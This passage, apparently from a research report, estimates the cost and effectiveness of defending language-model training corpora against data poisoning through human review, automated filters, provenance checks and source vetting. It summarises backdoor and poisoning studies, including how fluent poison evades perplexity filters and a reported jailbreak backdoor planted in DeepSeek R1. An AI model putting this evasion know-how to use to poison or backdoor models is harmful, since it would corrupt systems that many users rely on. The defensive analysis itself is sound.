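Software alone could not reliably distinguish hateful tweets from others. The researchers tried widely used hate speech classifiers and GPT-5.1, a general language model from OpenAI. None of the classifiers had a cut-off that gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging large numbers of harmless ones. The most common mistake was confusing ordinary insults with hate. Of the 0.5% of tweets the classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

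The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%, so roughly one in 22 tweets there was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall.

The researchers then simulated a team working down the ranking. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read each tweet, so *M* moderators could cover *M* × 100 × 8 ÷ 3 tweets a day. Pay was $20 an hour for English and less for languages spoken mainly in poorer countries. To estimate the size of the existing team, they took the company's 2023 count of its moderators and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech.

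With that team, review would have prevented 24.5% of people's exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages with known staffing. Tonneau and colleagues measured exposure by the likes, replies and shares that a tweet received in its first ten minutes. They also estimated the staff needed for two more ambitious goals across all eight languages:

| Goal | Moderators | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue | Approximate annual cost |
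|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 21,665 | 7.9% | $400 million |
| Put 80% of hateful tweets in front of a moderator | 26,654 | 16.6% | $840 million |

Preventing exposure is cheaper because a few tweets attract most attention. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no reaction in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% drew 80% of all reactions. The second goal also needs many more English-speaking moderators, who cost the most. If only one moderator read each tweet, at 200 tweets an hour, the costs of the two goals would fall to 1.3% and 2.8% of revenue.

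Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because the technology is inadequate. Their simulation supports this for English and German, where the estimated costs of preventing 80% of exposure were well below the largest fines regulators could impose. But the simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they are shown. The trained annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, with a kappa of 0.50, so a real team would miss some hateful tweets.

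### Whether a ranking would work for poison

The second goal is the one that matters for training data, because a model trains on a page whether or not anyone has visited it. Based on the researchers' estimate of the number of tweets, 26,654 moderators would read about 7.3% of them. The next table assumes that software could rank poisoned documents as well as it ranked hateful tweets, and that reviewers recognised 90% of the poisoned documents they read.

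| Part of the corpus that people read | Poisoned documents in it | Left in the corpus after review | Wages, 260 billion tokens | Wages, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3.2% | 125 | about 138 | $9 million | $500 million |
| Top 7.3% | 200 | 70 | $20 million | $1.1 billion |
| Everything | 250 | 25 | $270 million | $16 billion |

Reading the top 3.2% would leave more than 100 poisoned documents in the corpus. The attack failed to produce gibberish with 100, but it might work with more. Reading the top 7.3% would leave fewer than 100, at about a fourteenth of the cost of reading everything. Reviewers would still wrongly flag nearly 10,000 documents for each poisoned one they found, but the developer could delete everything flagged, since it would make up less than 1% of the corpus.

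That would be a practical defence for a wealthy company, if the ranking worked. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

The classifiers were trained on large collections of labelled hate speech, but no comparable collection of real poisoned documents exists, and examples from published experiments may not resemble what the next attacker writes. Hateful tweets also tend to share slurs and familiar targets, whereas poisoned documents may have nothing in common except their purpose. Most people who post hate are not trying to get past a particular classifier, while an attacker has good reason to avoid looking suspicious.

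Quality scores and perplexity, the obvious substitutes for a poison detector, can make poison look better than ordinary web text. Zhang and colleagues tested the prose from the service that feeds faulty material to crawlers. A classifier that rates educational value gave it an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb text. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, which means it was more predictable to a language model than real web pages were. A team that started with the lowest-quality or least predictable documents would reach much of this material late or never.

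People were good at recognising the faults in this material. When three annotators checked 322 of the service's documents for false facts, misused code and broken logic, their kappa was 0.92. Six language models given the same criteria agreed with the annotators' verdicts at only 0.16 to 0.57. With hate speech, by contrast, people often disagreed about individual tweets, but software could still rank most of the hateful ones near the top. Triage needs software to find the documents first, and software was worse than people at recognising this kind of poison. Stronger models might close the gap.

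If a ranking were no better than chance, the top 7.3% would contain about 18 of the 250 poisoned documents. Reviewers who read only that portion and caught every poisoned document in it would still miss the other 232.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Another way to divide the work is to let a language model judge every document and send people only the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this on content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They trained a small second model to predict the first model's mistakes from the probabilities the first model gave to each possible answer, its stated confidence, and whether it reported that the evidence or the rules were inconclusive.

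The researchers put a price on every mistake that slipped through and assumed that a human review cost about 64% as much. The clearest gain came from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on a set of roughly 900 text decisions:

| Method | Cases sent to people | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | $127 |
| Best simple rule based on the model's confidence | 331 | $132 |
| Trained predictor of mistakes | 148 | $38 |

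The simple rule sent so many correct decisions to people that it cost more than having no human review. On short videos, the trained predictor cut the cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22, but for three of the nine models it did no better than the best simple rule. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, the company behind the earlier comparison of moderators and AI models.

A developer would struggle to train such a predictor for poison, because the predictor learns from confirmed mistakes. The models got 10% to 20% of the video decisions wrong, which provided plenty of examples. A model that called every document clean would misclassify only about one in a million, leaving few mistakes to train on. The method also depends on the first model's output showing some uncertainty, and a mild, fluent product recommendation may not produce any.

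Bachar and colleagues had the model distinguish cases where it lacked evidence from cases that the written rules did not cover. That distinction could still be useful. A model screening for manipulation would probably report many cases that the rules did not cover, and these could help a developer decide what its reviewers should count as manipulative.

At $1.04 a document and about one poisoned document in a million, reviewers would spend $1.1 million on reading for each poisoned document they encounter. If a ranking worked as well for poisoned documents as the one for hate does, reading only its top 7.3% would lower that to about $100,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many of an attack's documents reviewers remove, since removing 50 out of 250 may leave the attack fully effective while removing 150 may stop it.

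### Which assumptions change the answer

Wages and reading speed make the largest difference to the cost of a full reading. The table varies them for the 260-billion-token corpus.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed: 300 or 130 words a minute | $217 million | $500 million |
| Pay: $5 or $30 an hour | $68 million | $406 million |
| Both together | $54 million | $750 million |

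The low estimate for both is probably unrealistic for English text. Brysbaert found that people read English more slowly when it is their second language, as it often would be where wages are $5 an hour. For the 15-trillion-token corpus, the same combinations give $3 billion and $43 billion.

Tonneau and colleagues cite a much faster pace for moderators, 600 to 800 items a day. To review that many web pages in eight hours, a person would have to read 940 to 1,250 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review that found people lose much of the meaning when they read more than 1,000 words a minute, so this pace is realistic for tweets but not for whole pages.

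Other assumptions matter less than they might seem to. A shorter working year means hiring more people but doesn't change the total wages. If documents are shorter, reviewers have more of them to judge and raise more false alarms, but the total number of words, and so the cost of reading them, stays the same. A developer could also reuse a reviewed corpus for its next model and pay people to read only the new pages.

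The number of poisoned documents an attack needs has a larger effect on sampling. If an attacker needed 2,500 of them instead of 250 to teach a harder behaviour, an audit of the smaller corpus would have to sample only a tenth as many documents and would cost about $325,000. But a developer can't assume that an attack will need that many.

Whether a company can afford to review a very large corpus depends on how good the ranking is. With a ranking as good as the one for hate speech, it could screen 15 trillion tokens for about $1.1 billion. Without one that good, it would have to spend around $16 billion or leave most of the corpus unread.

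How much the spending achieves depends on recall, the share of poisoned documents that reviewers catch. If people read all 260 billion tokens but caught only 14% of the 250 poisoned documents, 215 would remain. Paying for a better ranking or faster readers would not lower that number.

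## Automated filters tested on poisoned data

Software can scan a whole corpus for a tiny fraction of what human reviewers would cost. Whether it helps depends on how much poisoned text it catches and how much ordinary text it discards.

### How each kind of filter decides

Rule-based filters need very little computing, but they catch only what somebody thought to write a rule for.

Quality classifiers learn from examples instead. To select educational pages from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores. The smaller model had an F1 score of 82% on pages it had not seen. However, classifiers can define "quality" quite differently. When NVIDIA compared this classifier with another that favours informative text, only 368 websites appeared in both classifiers' top 1,000.

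A perplexity filter removes documents that a language model predicts unusually badly. This should catch strings of random characters, but a document's score is an average, so a short odd passage in a long, normal page may hardly change it. Some filters therefore delete one word at a time and check whether the rest becomes more predictable, which is slower because the model has to score the text again for every word.

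Outlier detectors represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They flag texts whose embeddings are far from the others. This method suits a narrow dataset, such as maths questions, better than the web, where many legitimate pages are unlike any others.

Deduplication compares documents to find repeated text and usually keeps one copy. The same comparisons could instead flag a strange phrase that appears on many unrelated pages, but they would also flag part numbers, song lyrics and standard legal wording.

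A language-model judge assesses each document according to written instructions. It is the closest substitute for a human reviewer because it can take the text's meaning into account. A knowledge-base check extracts factual claims and looks them up in a database of accepted facts, so it works only in fields that have such a database.

### What it would cost to filter 15 trillion tokens

Penedo and colleagues' classifier took 6,000 chip-hours on H100s, a type of AI chip, to score 15 trillion tokens. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that fastText, a simpler classifier that needs no AI chips, can do the same job in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how the company Essential AI produced more detailed labels, including each page's subject and type. It used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 24 trillion tokens in about 90,000 chip-hours.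 At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 56,000 chip-hours.

Language-model judges cost more. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) lists October 2026 prices of about $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev, a cheap model, and $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The table assumes 5 cents per CPU-hour, $3 per chip-hour and, as before, 1,000 tokens per document.

| Reader | Cost for 15 trillion tokens | Cost per million documents |
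|---|---|---|
| fastText classifier | $4,000 | 27 cents |
| Small neural classifier | $18,000 | $1.20 |
| Language model with 0.5 billion parameters | $170,000 | $11 |
| Jev as a judge | $630,000 | $42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge | $30 million | $2,000 |
| People | $16 billion | $1.04 million |

The figures for judges cover only the cost of reading the documents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, repeating 500 tokens of instructions for every document would add $15 million, and a 100-token explanation of every verdict would add another $15 million. That would bring the total to $60 million, still less than half a percent of the wages for human readers.

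A developer could avoid most of that cost by using a cheap filter to select documents for the judge. If the filter selected 8% of the documents, running GPT-6.1 Sol on them would cost about $2.4 million, but the model couldn't catch anything the filter had missed.

### The best result, on computer code

Programmers write repetitively, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of what comes next in a program. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this regularity to build a detector called KillBadCode. It starts with a model that predicts each token from the three before it. Training this model on 2,000 clean code samples is enough. The detector then deletes each token of each sample in turn and measures whether the remaining code becomes more predictable.

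A harmless but unusual name can also make one sample less predictable. The detector therefore adds up each token's effect across all the samples, treats the ten tokens with the largest totals as suspected triggers, and discards every sample that contains one. Of the methods tested here, this one is the closest to counting repetitions.

Sun and colleagues tested a detector on datasets for four programming tasks, using five kinds of poison and poisoning 1% of the samples. It caught every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations of task and poison. The paper reports an average false positive rate of 8.3%, although the individual results, which range from 0.5% to 23.4%, average closer to 7%.

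At 8.3%, about eight in nine flags would be wrong. The paper reports much higher precision, but its figures are consistent with a dataset in which half the samples are poisoned. Models trained on the cleaned data did their normal tasks about as well as before, so the false alarms did little harm. In the bug-finding task, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 99% to 34%, close to the 31% that a clean model produces through ordinary mistakes.

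Other methods did far worse on the same data. Two outlier detectors caught between 1% and 55% of the poison, depending on the method and the task. Both need a model already trained on the suspect data, so a developer would have to train one before checking a pretraining corpus. Another filter, which deleted words but judged each sample separately, flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones.

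Replacing the simple model with Code Llama, a much larger language model, didn't help either. Against one kind of poison, Code Llama wrongly flagged 92.9% of clean samples and took 21 hours, while the simple model flagged 3.8% and took 20 minutes. Sun and colleagues think Code Llama was less accurate because larger models use more of the surrounding code, so a single odd token affects their predictions less.

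The detector still had recall of about 95% when the researchers chose triggers meant to look more natural. Recall depended much more on the tokenizer, the software that splits code into tokens. In the bug-finding task, average recall fell from 100% to about 8% when the researchers switched tokenizers.

Nobody has shown that the method works when poison is as rare as it would be in a pretraining corpus. The lowest share Sun and colleagues tested was 1%. A trigger in 250 documents out of billions would be ranked against harmless unusual words that occur millions of times, so it might never reach the top ten. The method also depends on finding a trigger, which manipulative documents don't have.

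### Poison that reads normally

Perplexity filters have done badly on fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test on three small fine-tuning datasets. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two, with a cut-off that flagged fewer than 5% of clean examples. In all three, the typical poisoned example was more predictable than the typical clean one.

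The results for training examples that show a model's reasoning were similar. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a filter strict enough to catch 15% of the poisoned examples also discarded 18% of the clean ones. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found the same problem in text that AI research assistants fetch from the web. The poisoned passages were more fluent than ordinary users' posts, so a perplexity filter would have tended to remove the ordinary posts.

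A developer could reverse the filter and remove unusually predictable text. That would have worked quite well on two of the three fine-tuning datasets, where a poisoned example was more predictable than a clean one over 90% of the time. On web data, it would remove a lot of carefully edited prose and keep gibberish.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested a wider range of filters. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean maths questions and answers. The poison was meant to make the model reveal other people's training examples, a different aim from a backdoor. They applied three outlier detectors to the questions, the answers and both together, and had each flag the most unusual 2%.

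Five of the nine combinations caught none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378. It caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of what it flagged was poison.

A language-model judge caught only 4% of the poisoned examples, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it did no better than picking at random. It was instructed to rate examples on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy, and the poisoned examples looked fine on all of these. A judge with instructions written for this attack might have done better, but a developer would have to know about the attack to write them.

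The filters may have missed an easier clue, which is that the poisoned examples repeated the same few questions. One detector had 40% recall but only 2% precision on the questions. Because the researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, those figures imply that the 100 poisoned examples shared only about five different questions. Counting repeated questions might have exposed all 100, at least until an attacker learned to vary the wording.

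Some poison may be undetectable by any filter that checks only the data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a February 2026 study in which some poison survived every data-level defence the researchers tried, even when the defender knew the attack's aim.

### Checking facts and removing topics

Filters do better when a developer can specify exactly what they should look for. In medicine, a developer can use a knowledge graph, which stores accepted facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Alber and colleagues trained models on false vaccine claims, then used a knowledge graph to build a filter (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The filter caught 91.9% of unsafe answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

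However, this filter checks the model's answers, not its training documents, so it can protect a patient from a poisoned model but doesn't remove the poison. A developer could try the same check on training data, but it couldn't distinguish a new discovery from a false claim, because both would be missing from the graph. It also couldn't verify claims about things that no graph records, such as which brand of dehumidifier has unreliable pumps.

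The largest test on real pretraining text, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered out a whole topic, the biology relevant to weapons, to train models that knew little about it. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers, and kept 6,178 of the terms after further checks. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. A stricter version removed all such documents without using the classifier.

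The word list caught 98% of the target documents in a test set and flagged 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Filtering also reduced the models' knowledge of the topic. On questions about it that were hard to answer by elimination, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 43%, and the models trained on filtered data scored 34% to 35%. Random guessing would score 25%. The researchers found no loss of general ability.

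If a filter caught 98% of poisoned documents, an attacker would need 50 times as many to get the same number through. But poisoned documents lack the distinctive vocabulary of weapons-related biology, and there is no labelled set of them comparable to the roughly 198,000 documents on which O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology classifier.

Removing all documents on a topic, such as vaccines, would keep a model from learning false claims about it, but also from learning true ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is good at removing precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as a readiness to write toxic text. If so, filtering may be less useful against a broad slant than against a specific false fact.

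The table compares the tests. "Target" means poison in the first five rows, unsafe answers in the sixth, and the unwanted topic in the last.

| Filter and test | Material | Target's share | Target caught | Other material flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code naturalness, Sun and colleagues | Training sets for code tasks | 1% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Best outlier detector, Furukawa and Oprea | Fine-tuning examples | 2% | 39% | about 1% |
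| Language-model judge, Furukawa and Oprea | Fine-tuning examples | 2% | 4% | about 5% |
| Perplexity, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Fine-tuning examples | 50% | 0% to 3% | under 5% |
| Perplexity, *Thought-Transfer* | Reasoning examples | 50% | 15% | 18% |
| Knowledge graph, Alber and colleagues | Model answers | not reported | 92% | not reported |
| Topic word list, O'Brien and colleagues | Research papers and web pages | 36% | 98% | about 69% |

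The 69% in the last row is high because the researchers filled the test set with harmless documents that resembled the target. The list flagged a far smaller share of ordinary web text.

None of the five poison tests used pretraining text. The closest evidence is the simulation by Graf and colleagues, in which ordinary curation filters removed planted text at about the same rate as normal text. So nobody knows how well a dedicated poison filter would work on a full pretraining corpus, and the results on fine-tuning data are not encouraging.

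### The good text that filters remove

Banerjee and Aarne argue that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poisoned documents for an attack. They imagine a future corpus of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker would have to get 250,000 poisoned documents into the corpus for 250 to survive, and those 250,000 would be only about 0.0003% of the text.

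That share is tiny, but it is 1,000 times as many documents as the attacker would need without the filter. If only 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus, as Graf and colleagues estimate, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages. A filter with 99.9% recall would therefore be an excellent defence, but no known filter comes close to that on fluent poison.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never flags clean text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. With an 8.3% false positive rate, a filter would delete about 1.2 billion of the 15 billion documents in a large corpus. A rate of 0.1% would still delete 15 million, or 60,000 for each document in a batch of 250 poisoned ones.

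Removing even 0.1% of a corpus can skew it, because filters don't delete at random. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and recorded whose names were removed. A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap comes from pornography, which a developer may want to remove anyway. Still, all five filters aimed at harmful language removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

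The filters also flagged different text as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged. Deleting everything that either one flagged would remove more harmful text but also more good text.

The two quality filters in the study removed much more text but were worse at finding harm. One favoured text resembling Wikipedia. It discarded 15% of all sentences but kept 90.5% of those the other filters had flagged as toxic (the paper gives 93.5% elsewhere), so it was more likely to keep a toxic sentence than an average one. The other quality filter discarded 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of the toxic ones.

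Outsiders can seldom check how much good text commercial developers' filters remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only in general terms.

### Auditing the trained model

A developer can also look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne describe black-box tests, in which auditors prompt the model and look for suspicious answers, and white-box tests, in which they examine its internal workings.

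Auditors who prompt a model can find a bias that affects every user, such as answers that favour one government, but they are much less likely to find a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used public text to plant a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 model that let users bypass its safeguards. Pliny already knew the trigger. The account they cite is also partly Pliny's own, so it isn't independent confirmation.

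According to Banerjee and Aarne, white-box tests can often find backdoors that prompting misses. These tests are expensive on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and an attacker may design a backdoor to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both white-box and prompt-based tests at every stage of training. One backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents became far stronger after the first stage of post-training, which shows why testing at every stage matters.

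When an audit finds a specific harmful behaviour, the data team can also try to trace it back to the documents that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier than filtering for poison in general, but they still list it as an open problem.

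## Provenance: checking where documents come from

A document's provenance is the record of where it came from, who could edit it and whether it has changed since somebody collected it. Filters that judge wording are unlikely to catch a planted page that reads like an honest one, but the two pages may have different histories. A reviewer can check those histories without having to recognise poison in the text.

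### Data that changes after someone has checked it

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured two weaknesses in how developers obtain data. The first affects datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million captioned images, and users have to download the images from the original websites. By then a website may have a new owner and show something else. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images.

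That is more than an attack needs. In a simulation, they chose ten pictures and tried to make a model misidentify each one by replacing 1,000 images, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack worked for six. They also looked for signs that anyone had done this to LAION-400M or an older dataset, and found none.

The second weakness affects Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. Volunteers undo a bad edit quickly, but if the edit is there when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English copy. The median across the languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

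### Hashes and delayed snapshots

The standard defence against the first weakness is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A dataset's maintainer can publish the hash of every file, and the downloading software can discard any file whose hash no longer matches.

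Rejecting files that don't match their original hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. In one 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, because websites routinely resize and recompress images. A developer who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the images still available. A more tolerant hash ignores small changes, but attackers can make a poisoned image that passes it.

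The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular downloading tool, but LAION-400M's maintainers left it optional. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked that protection.

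Text corpora such as FineWeb usually contain the text itself, so the first weakness matters less for them. A hash can still show whether someone has altered the corpus since its release. But if a page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, its hash will match.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a single bad edit at a random moment would have about a 10% (2.5 ÷ 24) chance of ending up in the copy. Wikipedia could also make the copy, wait, and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of vandalism left in the copy from 50% to 10%.

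The delay lets AI developers benefit from human review without paying for it, because volunteers already do the work. But it helps only with edits that the volunteers recognise as bad, and the percentages leave out vandalism that nobody noticed. It also helps less with articles that get little attention and in languages with few editors. Wikipedia's staff acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the copying process.

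### Crawled pages have no trusted original

Governments now recommend these defences. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use hashes and digital signatures, to record every change to their data in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, and to ask their suppliers to certify that datasets contain no known compromised data.

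The guidance says that much of this doesn't work for crawled web pages. Hashes can't protect these pages because nobody has checked an original version of each one, and honest websites may change completely between visits. The guidance calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

For developers that do use web data, the NSA and its partners repeat a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to trust information only if it appears on many different websites. This would force an attacker to plant more copies, but a campaign of 250 sites that all complain about the same brand of dehumidifier would still pass. The test would also reject original work that appears on only one site, such as a hobbyist's guide. The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, but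 that hardly helped against the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

Signed credentials could give a page the trusted original it lacks. *Content Credentials*, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), lets creators attach a signed record of who made a file and what has changed since. The standard is voluntary, and mainly companies that work with images have adopted it. Dublin Core, a group that maintains standards for describing documents, lists Adobe's photo software and cameras from Nikon, Sony and Leica as products that use it.

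Credentials are more awkward to use with text. An older version of C2PA's guidance explains that a plain text file can't hold a credential, so the publisher has to store it separately. Nobody appears to have measured how much web text has a credential, but the share is probably tiny, so a developer who accepted only pages with credentials would have almost nothing to train on.

Even if every document were signed, the signatures would not show whether the documents were honest. A dehumidifier maker could sign a misleading review of a rival's product, and the credential would correctly show who signed it.

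### Corpora built from chosen sources

A developer can avoid most of the open web by training only on selected sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest English collection of this kind, drawn from 30 sources that include research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and computer code. All of the material is out of copyright or under licences that let anyone reuse it.

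The team did much of the selection by hand. Software searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable licence, but it made many mistakes, such as keeping a whole page because one photograph on it was free to use, so the team checked the 1,000 largest websites and kept 537. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels themselves, because uploaders often put a false licence on other people's videos.

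The filtered dataset is small by current standards. It takes up 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens judging by the team's training figures. That is about 5% of the Olmo 3 pool and just over 1% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kandpal and colleagues repeated many sources six times to get one trillion tokens of training text.

Their models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as older models of the same size trained on similar amounts of ordinary web text. Qwen3 did better on most tests, as expected with at least 18 times as much training. The new models were strong on scientific knowledge and weaker on everyday common sense. The team thinks this may be because the collection has few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies or sport, so it would have little text like the guide to straightening bicycle wheels.

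Choosing sources by licence also doesn't exclude writing by strangers. By the team's breakdown of its training mix, about 20% of the tokens come from question-and-answer sites, discussions of code and chat logs, and another 10% from wikis. Many of these sites have moderators, which is an advantage over a random web page, but the public still writes the text. An open licence isn't evidence of honesty either. The openly licensed news sites in the collection include Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, and Propastop, an Estonian blog that exposes propaganda.

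KL3M, another open collection, is more strictly sourced and consists almost entirely of government documents. But when Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several collections, the model trained on KL3M scored lower on every test than the one trained on their own collection. A developer who wants fewer unknown authors may have to accept a less capable model.

### Reviewing websites instead of pages

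Developers who need more text than this could have people review websites rather than pages. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, has shown that such work is feasible on a modest scale. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes the group's library, which records the sources, licences and creators of popular datasets, and reports that the documentation on Hugging Face is often wrong.

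*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined whether website owners had agreed to AI training. It covered the websites behind three public corpora, which drew on 15.9 million, 33.2 million and 45.2 million domains (a domain is a website's main address, such as wikipedia.org). Annotators earning $25 to $30 an hour labelled about 6,000 domains, including the 2,000 that supplied the most text to each corpus. They recorded each site's purpose, whether it had advertisements and whether users wrote most of its content, but they were not looking for poisoned documents.

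How much this approach could cover depends on how unevenly documents are spread across domains. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports that in 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million had fewer. At 1,000 tokens per document, the text contains about 200 million documents. The 18,500 larger domains therefore supply at least 9% of them, but estimating their actual share requires a further assumption.

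If the number of domains with more than *x* documents is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, a common pattern for the sizes of cities and websites, the two counts give an *a* of about 0.97. With *a* close to 1, domains with 1 to 10 documents supply about as many documents in total as those with 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000, and so on. The size of the largest domain also needs a limit. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most common domain in C4, an older web corpus, supplied less than 0.05% of it. Here, 0.05% would be 100,000 documents.

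With that limit, the formula gives a total of 199 million documents, close to the 200 million expected. The table shows how many domains people would have to review, starting with the largest. It also compares the cost of that review, at one hour and $30 per domain, with the cost of reading the same documents at $1.04 each.

| Share of documents covered | Domains to review | Cost of reviewing domains | Cost of reading the documents |
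|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18,500 | $0.6 million | $94 million |
| 50% | about 34,000 | $1 million | $104 million |
| 80% | about 1.1 million | $34 million | $166 million |
| 100% | 14.7 million | $440 million | $208 million |

Half the documents in the corpus come from 0.2% of the domains, and reviewing those domains would cost about a hundredth as much as reading the documents. The other half would still come from domains that nobody had examined. Investigating the smallest sites costs more than reading all their pages in the corpus, because most have only a few.

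These figures are rough. If the largest domain had a million documents instead of 100,000, the top 18,500 domains would supply about 56% of the text instead of 45%. There would still be too many small domains for people to review.

Some large domains are also poor units for review because they host writing by a huge number of people. The biggest sources in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) include Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr, and approving any one of them would mean approving everyone who writes there. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites of mainly user-written content supplied between 28% and 40% of the tokens in their three corpora, though with wide margins of error. Ordinary news sites may also carry comments from the public.

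The most carefully edited sites are also becoming harder to use. In April 2024, between 20% and 33% of the tokens from the largest domains came from sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler, up from less than 3% a year earlier. News sites accounted for much of the increase. A developer who respects these blocks will depend more on the small sites that nobody has reviewed.

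Source review would be much easier in languages with little text online. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from Bible and Wikipedia sites, and the researchers' list of these sites has only 22 domains. One person could check them all in a few days, but individual Wikipedia edits would still need checking, and most of Wikipedia's smaller editions were easier to poison than the English one.

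### Investigating new and connected sites

People can't review millions of small domains, so software would have to choose which ones they investigate. Existing lists of unreliable sites cover only a small share of domains. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists and adds each site's age, popularity, security warnings and record with fact-checkers, but it covers 2,672 domains, at most 0.02% of those in the Common Crawl sample. Lists also miss text copied to other sites, where most of the Chinese state-coordinated text turned up.

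Language models can rate any domain, but they have little information about obscure ones. In *CrediBench* (2025), models gave no rating for between 20% and 40% of domains, almost always because they lacked information. Letting them search the web reduced that share to about 5%. Their ratings were off by about 15% of the scale on average, and by more than 70% in the worst case.

The ratings they do give to new sites can be little more than guesses. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes how Meta's Llama 3.3 rated sites it had never encountered. Llama classified migrationcenter.co.uk as a specialist immigration site because of its name, although human raters consider it unreliable. It correctly gave another site a low rating, but only because it could find nothing about the site, so an honest new blog would probably have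 got the same rating.

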